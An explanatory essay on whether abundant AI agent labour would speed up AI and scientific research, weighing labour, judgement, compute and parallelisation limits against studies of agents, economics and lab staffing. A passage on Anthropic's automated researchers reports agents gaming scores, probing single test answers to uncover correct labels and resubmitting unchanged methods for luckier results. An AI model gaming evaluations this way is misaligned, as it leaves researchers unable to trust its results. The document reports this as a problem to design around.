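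Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, ran a similar search on a small language model. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he had spent months tuning its training by hand. He then left an agent to work overnight, and it found settings he had missed. On the podcast No Priors, he said he had forgotten to apply weight decay (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small) to one part of the network and hadn't tuned the optimiser well enough. The settings also interact, so changing one can require changing the others.

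*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a larger but still small model train 11% faster. Only about one trial in 35 produced an improvement, but each trial used few resources and had a clear score. Karpathy expects the method to work for any measure that can be evaluated reasonably efficiently, but is less hopeful about "softer" work that is hard to measure. His training program was also only 630 lines long, and those at leading companies are orders of magnitude longer.

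Some critics replied that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that search for good model designs and settings automatically. Karpathy called one of those methods useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Karpathy's own task. They gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of training time, in five-minute trials, and ran every search three times. The older methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges people had chosen. The scores below measure prediction error, so lower is better.

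| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 |
| Random search | 0.987 |
| Agent that edits the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| Best older method | 0.9768 |
| Older method combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent and the best older method scored too closely for three repetitions to show which is better. Newer models might do better, but on this task most of the gain came from having a clear score and trials that needed few resources, and a mechanical search could exploit both. That is good evidence that quantity can replace judgement. It also means that AI companies had this kind of labour, in the form of mechanical search, long before they had agents, and they still needed researchers. Agents add most where nobody has defined the settings in advance, as was done with the 14 in this task, or where the next step is to try a new method.

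### Searches for new methods

Wen and colleagues gave agents a problem of that kind. Developers may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and the project studied a small-scale version in which a weak language model teaches a stronger one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each method was scored by how much of the accuracy gap it closed between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and that strong model 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

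In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days and scored 0.97. The agents proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The two people spent less time and only adapted published methods, so the comparison doesn't show the best that human researchers could do. The researchers also chose the problem and designed the score, and the paper says the problem was unusually well suited to automation.

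The best method carried over well to mathematics, scoring 0.94, but less well to code, scoring 0.47. The second-best worked for mathematics but worsened results on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, performance rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They tried only one method there, in a simple form, so a better attempt might succeed. But an agent searching for a high score will use any peculiarity of its models and data, and a method that depends on those peculiarities may not work elsewhere.

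Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried to guard against this. Their agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to retrain small models that showed one of ten faults, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method was given about 30 minutes of training on one processor and had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once without harming the model's general abilities. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real.

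The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. In all ten cases, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier project had. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with relevant publications each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

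That comparison favours the agents in two ways. First, the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, whereas an agent whose method failed the check on general abilities could try again. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both improved the score and passed that check. Second, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, random variation would have put the highest score, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

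The agents' clearest advantage is price. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the processors that train the models. Eight hours of one person's work therefore cost as much as 300 agent-hours, which is more than the 240 that five agents use in the full 48 hours. If a laboratory can test 150 of the agents' ideas for less than it pays a researcher to propose one, the agents' ideas don't need to be better than the researcher's.

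The two projects had different results on whether human direction helps agents. In the weak-to-strong project, agents that started from different, deliberately vague suggestions made much faster progress. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, which made many of their trials correlated. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

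Published research may explain the difference. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of a single published technique, which apparently needed refinement more than replacement. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' initial literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4%, although this compares only one run with the survey and one without. If the effect is real, the agents did well without a senior researcher's guidance partly because they could draw on published work.

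Both teams also caught agents gaming the score. In the weak-to-strong project, one trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can't exploit, which is a task for people with good judgement.

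In a further trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. However, the agent had optimised for this audit, while Anthropic's training has to cover many other kinds of behaviour.

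### A company with a week instead of a year

People who argue that cheap labour speeds research up also use a thought experiment about research as a whole. It compares three imaginary AI companies that have the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
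| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents an ordinary company after AI systems have taken over its research. It has the same 10 million processors as the normal company, but its 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. One calendar year for them is therefore equivalent to 50 years with a fiftieth of the processors.

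Intuitively, the slow company would achieve very little in its week. The thought experiment's proponent guesses that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to achieve as much. If losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, then gaining even more should speed it up by at least as much, and the proponent's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why labour matters so much more below its present level than above it.

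An elasticity of substitution below one would explain that. Ignoring differences in quality, the slow company has about 1/250 of the normal company's labour, and the automated company has 2,500 times as much. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight. At an elasticity of 0.5, the slow company produces less than a hundredth of what the normal company does, and the automated company produces only twice as much as the normal company. At an elasticity of 1, the slow company produces a sixteenth as much as the normal company, and the automated company produces 50 times as much. The intuition about the slow company is consistent with both elasticities, so we can't use it to choose between them.

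The proponent replies that nothing suggests human researchers happen to work at the point where extra labour stops helping. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than humans could use the same argument to conclude that working at human speed would barely help them. The computing power behind AI research has also grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, and researchers have found uses for it throughout.

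That history is less reassuring if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models. Those experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown, so researchers may not be able to run many more of them than before. Critics also doubt that the slow company is a fair comparison. It would have 625,000 processors per researcher and too little time to finish a normal large training run, so it would do badly partly because today's methods don't suit it. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed better methods, and its lack of labour would hold it back less.

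Duplication would reduce the gain as well, since a thousand research groups may make the same discoveries many times over. Under a pessimistic assumption, 50 times as many researchers would have the effect of only about five times as many. But duplication doesn't cancel the advantage of speed, because a researcher who works 50 times as fast can learn from each result before she tries the next idea.

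The automated company's staff also match the best researchers in the world, so it has abundant judgement as well as abundant labour. A more direct test of cheap labour would give the normal company 200,000 competent beginners but no additional senior staff. Someone could accept the twentyfold guess for the automated company and still expect the normal company to gain very little from the beginners.

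## The case that experiments and time set the limit

Even a company whose 200,000 researchers all had excellent judgement would have to test their ideas. If its cluster can run 20 large experiments a month, the company gets 20 results a month, however many people are waiting. People who take the third position think AI research already works like this, or soon will. When ideas have to wait for processors, for time on an instrument, or for a slow process to finish, extra assistants lengthen the queue, and better judgement helps mainly by getting the right ideas tested first.

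### Five researchers on 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. Each copy would have that person's skills and think 30 times as fast, for a total of 900 times the labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate processors.

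The copies would include the senior researchers, so judgement would be as abundant as labour. Most interviewees still expected the running time of experiments to hold progress back, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for processors. The table converts their estimates into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one large project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 for the next 30 |
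| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for the next 3 years' worth, about 3 for the next 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for the next 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for the next 10 |

Forethought summarises these as a speed-up of between 2 and 20, which is very little for 900 times the labour. If labour and compute have equal weight in the constant-elasticity formula, a speed-up of 2 implies an elasticity of about 0.5, and a speed-up of 20 implies about 0.93. Both elasticities are below one, so there is a limit to how much extra labour alone can speed up research. That limit is a factor of 2 in the first case and many thousands in the second, which is too high to be a practical constraint.

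The estimates are also compatible with no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending, which would give labour a weight of about a third. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, 900 times the labour would make research about 10 times faster.

The interviewees disagreed most about how much more the copies could learn from the same processors.

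| Change | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment has bugs | 5% faster | 2 to 5 times as fast |
| Better-designed experiments | 10% to 15% faster | 2 to 5 times as fast |
| Smaller experiments wherever possible | 5% faster | 10 times as fast |
| Better allocation of people and processors | 5% faster | 10 to 100 times as fast |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bug. One researcher would include running an experiment that turns out to ask the wrong question, and avoiding all such mistakes would save far more than avoiding coding errors. The researchers expected larger gains for small experiments, because most of their cost is in writing the code. Large experiments lose little time to bugs, since teams usually find them in small trial runs first. Some work needs few processors, and one interviewee thought that fine-tuning (further training of an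 existing model for a particular use) is limited more by a shortage of talent than of compute.

Forethought found the five through its own professional contacts, and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also gave their estimates before agents could do much research, so they were guessing about a kind of workforce nobody had used. The scenario favours labour in one way, because a real company has to choose between running agents and running experiments on the same processors.

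### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to work out the elasticity from what companies bought. They assume that a company chooses the cheapest mix of computing power and staff for the research it wants to do. When processors get cheaper relative to salaries, it uses more computing power per employee, and the size of the change reveals the elasticity:

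ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of a unit of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Then σ is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2, so compute and labour look like good substitutes. But suppose the company's largest models have also grown a hundredfold, so an experiment close to their size needs 100 times the computing power. Each of these experiments now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour, so the elasticity between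 experiments and labour is zero.

Whitfill and Wu's first specification combines labour with computing power, and their second combines labour with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models.

| Input combined with labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 |

An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A company with enough labour could keep speeding up its research without more processors if the first estimate is right, but if the second is right, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

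The second estimate depends heavily on an assumed ratio of research spending to training spending. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is proportional to this ratio, so they in effect assumed that this number never changed. If companies actually ran fewer of these experiments as the price rose, the elasticity is higher than the estimate. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

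The first estimate is based on better data but is less stable. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below one is quite possible. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies that the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. Both specifications also treat all staff as interchangeable, so neither can distinguish a shortage of senior researchers from a shortage of engineers.

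Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each of them discovers. That would avoid most of these problems, but it would be expensive if it had to include near-frontier experiments.

### Getting more from the same processors

The choice between the two specifications depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a crux in the debate over rapid self-improvement by AI. One of Forethought's interviewees gave examples of methods that might fail in small models but work in large ones. One was training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tried it only on the smaller models might have abandoned it.

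Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute limits research less than this suggests. Researchers need compute only to run experiments. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. It can also stop failing experiments early, improve its software, or work on things that need little compute, such as the tools and instructions around a finished model. Progress can continue as long as one of these routes works.

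More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more near-frontier experiments, though, if it uses the efficiency gain to train a more capable model, because the training run and the experiments near its size then need as much computing power as before. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. It argues that progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck.

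That reply is strong only if researchers have kept finding new algorithms at the same rate, and we don't know that they have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from a handful of innovations that help more as models grow. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* cites experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 that found this pattern. Efficiency could therefore have kept rising because companies used old innovations in larger models, even while new discoveries became rarer.

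Forethought also doubts that elasticities from other industries apply to AI research. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing would cap the speed-up from unlimited labour at about six. But a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model, and such estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Forethought thinks a cap below ten is implausible and the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Even on this fairly optimistic view, a shortage of compute could remove two-thirds of the gain, because 1,000 times the labour gives a speed-up of about 10 at an elasticity of 0.83, compared with 32 at an elasticity of 1.

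Agents can use a lot of compute when they search for improvements. In a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to bring a small language model to a fixed standard with as little training as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents ran about 10,000 experiments, using about 14,000 hours of H200 processor time. They cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the processor time would cost $35,000, or $17,500 for each 1%. METR (2026) estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour. These figures don't show that people are cheaper, because METR's leaves out the compute that people use and Prime Intellect's processors would otherwise have been idle. But cheap labour can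 still make research expensive, because someone has to pay for the compute its experiments use.

### Judgement when experiments are scarce

Judgement is worth more when trials are expensive or limited in number. Suppose one idea in ten works. The table compares the number of successes in a month for a researcher who picks ideas at random and one who always knows which will work.

| Ideas available | Experiments the laboratory can run | Successes, random choice | Successes, perfect choice |
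|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

With 20 experiments, a perfect judge does five to ten times as well as someone who picks at random. With 1,000, the laboratory can test every idea, so her judgement adds nothing. In the first two rows, the assistants' 900 extra ideas double the perfect judge's successes but do not help the researcher who picks at random. If experiments are scarce, labour that produces ideas therefore complements judgement.

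Researchers disagree about how much better laboratories could get at choosing experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees thought people were already good at it and that noisy results leave little room for improvement. Another thought that a few experiments account for most of the value, so choosing better could bring a large gain. Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best, instead of its median. The group is very small, but its answers suggest that these researchers think talent can still make a substantial difference despite limits on compute.

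### Work that cannot happen all at once

More processors would not remove every delay. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A factory that doubles all its inputs can double its output, but when two research teams make the same discovery, the second team's work adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different tasks, have people or agents do them at the same time, and combine the results.

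Trammell therefore makes effective research input the lesser of two quantities:

effective input = min(raw input, capacity to divide and combine work)

Suppose a laboratory has 50 researchers and could usefully employ 100 at once. Doubling its staff doubles its effective input. If it then adds 10,000 agents, its effective input stays at 100 researchers until something raises the limit, such as a better tool for coordinating agents or a simulator that lets engineers test changes to a factory in parallel.

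What happens after AI systems take over research depends on how fast that capacity improves.

| Growth of the capacity to divide and combine work | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | It accelerates as much as in models without the limit |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research input | It still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | It may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

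Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more, because laboratories improved their organisation about as fast as they grew. Agents could multiply the workforce much faster. He also expects the capacity to jump when agents replace people, because copies are easier to coordinate. Nobody has measured how large the jump would be, or how fast the capacity would grow afterwards. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly repeat work.

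Part of the limit comes from experiments that depend on earlier ones. If a project needs five training runs of three weeks each, and the researchers must see each result before they design the next run, the project takes at least 15 weeks. A thousand researchers can run a thousand such projects side by side, but they can't shorten any of them without faster chips or a better plan. In a test by SkyPilot, whose software runs AI jobs on rented processors, one agent with 16 processors took about 8 hours to reach the same result as a simulated search that ran one experiment at a time for about 72 hours. The faster search used about 1.8 times as much compute, 128 processor-hours instead of 72.

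Economists usually represent the waste from duplicated work with an exponent λ, so that the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter. If λ is 0.5, 100 times the effort brings only ten times the progress. Another hundredfold increase would still bring another tenfold gain, so the formula puts no upper limit on the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill object that it would allow enough researchers to make unlimited progress in five minutes, a result that Trammell's rule avoids.

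Copies of one model are especially likely to repeat each other, as Anthropic's agents did in the weak-to-strong project. They also share errors. If n equally reliable judges have errors with a correlation of c between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of

n/[1 + (n − 1)c]

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 copies are worth about nine independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. At 0.5, the most they can be worth is two. Trammell notes that even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He regards this as a severe limitation of today's models, but expects developers eventually to make groups of agents more varied than groups of people.

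Nathan Lambert makes a similar case in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his AI newsletter, Interconnects. He accepts that AI systems are helping to build their successors, but expects repetition and other losses to grow as companies add agents and compute, making progress closer to linear than explosive. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can get more from 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. He expects the models to have the same problem when they assign the tasks themselves.

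Lambert illustrates the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, the speed-up is

1/[(1 − p) + p/n]

Under Amdahl's law, when 90% of the work is divisible, four agents give a speed-up of 3.1, 40 give 8.2 and 400 give 9.8, and no number of agents can give more than ten. The law assumes that the divisible part splits perfectly, so duplication and supervision would lower these figures. Lambert adds that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, and that the best researchers are valuable because they make many improvements work together, while agents mostly optimise one score at a time.

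These arguments rest on experience, without measurements of how much work agents duplicate. Lambert's claim that it will be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at a single problem already looks too strong. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since used as many as 10,000 agents for a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow. We don't know how many of those agents did anything useful, however, and mathematics is an easy case because agents can search for a proof and check much of it without waiting for an experiment.

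### Instruments, specimens and seasons

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people. In his account, mathematics would speed up first. His example is a public table of the largest known networks in 126 categories, each with a set number of links per point and a maximum distance between points. Contributors replaced records 192 times between January and early October 2026, across 80 categories. The increase in new records coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can search for and check such results, though data for earlier years are incomplete and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the increase.

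Other sciences need measurements that reasoning can't supply, and some of these can't be made later if they are missed. Particle accelerators have limited beam time, and telescopes have fixed observing schedules. Someone also has to prepare the specimen, pass a safety review, and record the state of the instrument so that others can interpret the data.

DeBardeleben illustrates this with an imaginary search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, and the instrument schedule has room to measure two. If the agents propose 20,000 compositions, the laboratory still measures two. The extra work helps only if it leads to a better pair. If better simulations raise each candidate's chance of success from 10% to 30%, for example, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

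Those simulations depend on earlier measurements, and their errors may affect every candidate. Using several AI models won't necessarily help, because models with similar training data can make the same mistake. DeBardeleben recommends that facilities reserve some time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. This means fewer measurements in the short run, but without these experiments an efficient laboratory could spend all its time refining one wrong idea.

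His argument suits national laboratories, whose instruments and restricted data would become more valuable if he is right. It is also a thought experiment that doesn't estimate how much faster any field would advance with extra labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a rough way to estimate this. It divides research effort into thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of American research and development spending. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, 900 times as much thinking would multiply research effort by about 117, before any loss from duplication.

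An elasticity of 1 is probably much too high for laboratory science. Wages pay for technicians' manual work as well as scientists' thinking, and an elasticity of 1 implies that more thinking can always make up for fewer measurements. A team that studies wheat may be able to design its next trial in a minute, but it still has to wait for the crop to grow.

Automated laboratories can relax some of these limits. DeBardeleben describes closed-loop laboratories, in which agents choose an experiment, run the instruments, analyse the result and choose the next experiment. They work best where specimens and procedures are standard, and help less with field campaigns, unique observations or very large facilities. One of Forethought's interviewees thought the best use of abundant AI labour in fields such as robotics would be to build laboratories that return physical results faster. Until those laboratories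 exist, the extra labour has to share existing instruments.

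## What adding junior people has done to research output

Laboratories hired cheap labour long before AI agents existed. Students, technicians and postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate but hold temporary posts) do much of the practical work in the life sciences. Their names appear on the resulting papers, so researchers can compare a group's size with its output. It is still hard to tell whether extra junior people raise output, because a group that publishes a lot wins grants, hires with the money and gets better applicants. A large group may therefore be productive for reasons unrelated to its size.

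### How much each member of a laboratory adds

For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker wrote to 2,849 academics who ran biology groups at British universities and asked how many people worked for them. They analysed 398 replies from group heads who had spent the past five years at the same institution. The average group had 7.3 members, including the head, and had published 22 papers in those five years. A group twice the size of another had typically published about 1.5 times as many papers. Its papers also appeared in more prominent journals and received more citations each, but both differences were below 10%.

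These figures look like diminishing returns, as if each recruit added less than the last. But when Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of papers, a curve did no better:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the head)

| Members other than the head | Papers in five years | Papers per person, including the head |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
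| 12 | 32.9 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 55.7 | 2.2 |

Each extra member adds 1.9 papers, whatever the size of the group. Output per person falls only because the head's ten papers are averaged over more people. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the claim that senior time is scarce, since a head with no time left for supervision would gain nothing from another student. However, most of the groups had fewer than ten members, so this estimate is least reliable for large groups, where the head is most likely to run out of time. The head may also write fewer papers of her own as the group grows.

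Experience makes a big difference. A postdoc added about 3.5 papers in five years, a doctoral student 1.5 and other researchers (mostly research assistants) 2.0, while the number of technicians had no significant effect. A group head added about as many as five average members. Cook and colleagues conclude that Britain would get more papers by paying for more heads with small groups, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a head. They think people are unlikely to be that cheap, and they accept that appointing more heads would probably lower their average quality. By the same calculation, large groups would be the better choice if labour became cheap enough, for example if an assistant added a fifth as many papers as a head for a tenth of the cost.

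The study can't show that extra staff caused the extra papers. It measured each group's size near the end of the period in which it counted papers, so heads may have hired staff with grants that their papers helped them win. Heads of small or unproductive groups may also have been less willing to reply. The ten papers credited to a head include collaborations in which other groups did much of the work. The papers had 9.3 authors on average, and the heads were first or last author, the usual positions for a project's leader, on only about half.

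The annual reports of the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named every member of every laboratory. In *Bringing the lab back in*, Conti and Liu (2015) used these reports to follow 119 laboratory heads and 5,694 other members between 1966 and 2000. They compared changes in each laboratory's staff with the number of papers it published and with its chance of a "breakthrough", which they defined as a paper in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

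| Type of staff | Contribution to the number of papers | Contribution to breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs with their own fellowships | Largest | Clear |
| Postdocs without fellowships | Large | None detected |
| Graduate students | Small | Similar to postdocs with fellowships |
| Technicians | None detected | Important |

A count of papers would therefore have led the department to hire postdocs and neglect its students and technicians. One possible reason the technicians matter is that they keep difficult experiments going for years, each of which may end in a single important paper. But a laboratory already close to a major result may also find it easier to pay for a technician. Selection could equally explain the difference between the two kinds of postdoc, because an outside panel judged the fellowship holders promising.

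MIT's graduate students are also unusually able. In the British groups, having more students was associated with publishing in slightly less prominent journals. *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function* (Conti and Liu, 2013) followed 991 graduate students and 2,427 postdocs at MIT and found that even there, about 35% produced no paper during their training. The others averaged about three.

Later trainees took longer to become productive. Those who joined in the 1990s stayed about a year longer than those who joined in the early 1970s, and the students among them who had not yet published were about 30% less likely to do so in any given year. That fits Jones's argument that newcomers have more and more to learn. A shortage of permanent jobs could also explain it, by keeping people in temporary posts for longer. The trends become weaker when the analysis allows for conditions in the year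 each trainee joined. Although each trainee produced less, the average laboratory's output rose from four papers a year in the 1970s to six in the 1990s, while it added mostly postdocs.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

A senior researcher's sudden death comes close to removing her while leaving everything else unchanged, so it can be used to measure her contribution. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They compared each of the scientists' coauthors at medical schools with a similar researcher whose eminent collaborator was still alive. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

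Since a sudden death has nothing to do with how well a coauthor's work is going, this is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of large and small laboratories. The effect is also larger than it looks, because the scientists who died had an average of 47 such coauthors each. If the coauthors were equally productive, their combined loss equaled the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the dead scientist's own work.

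The coauthors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Output fell more among those who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist, or whose dead collaborator's papers were especially well cited. The difference between the closest, most recent collaborators and the rest was small and statistically insignificant, which suggests that the main loss was not a partner's skills. Losing a patron doesn't seem to explain the decline either, because output fell no more among coauthors of scientists with good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder. Si and Wang (2026) used a new measure of intellectual closeness and found something similar: after an eminent scientist's death, the amount of high-quality work fell significantly only among intellectually close collaborators.

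This supports the view that one person's good judgement is also valuable to others. It doesn't show that judgement is scarcer than labour, because nobody has a comparable figure for scientists who suddenly lost a postdoc. The coauthors were also established faculty members, so the study measures what senior people do for their peers, not their students.

A larger follow-up, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), compared subfields in which one of 452 eminent researchers had died with similar subfields that had no such death. Papers by the dead researchers' collaborators fell by about 21%, but papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. Within five years, the increase had made up for the whole loss.

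The newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most had done little or no previous work in the subfield. They took on its central questions but drew on other literature, and they seldom cited the scientist who had died. There was little sign that eminent scientists had used their influence over grants and journals to keep newcomers out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure on her own subject. After her death, though, fewer entered where her close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

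So an eminent researcher can make her collaborators more productive and also keep a subfield working in her direction. If the same is true of AI research, a company that gives all its agents to its best-known researcher may advance her programme a lot but miss ideas that a less eminent colleague would have tried. The size of the gain from newcomers is uncertain because they presumably gave up other work to enter the subfield, and the study doesn't measure what their old fields lost.

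### Large and small teams

People who doubt that adding researchers brings new ideas often cite a study of team size that *Nature* published in 2019. In the preprint, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They used a disruption index, which shows whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on, or together with it:

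D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, one cites both and three cite only its references, D is 0.5. A score of 1 means the new paper has completely replaced its references in later citations, and −1 means that every paper that cites it also cites them.

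Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Larger teams more often built on recent, popular work. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained, which can't be explained by original people preferring to work alone. It could still arise if the same person tries a strange idea with one colleague and joins 20 others for an established programme.

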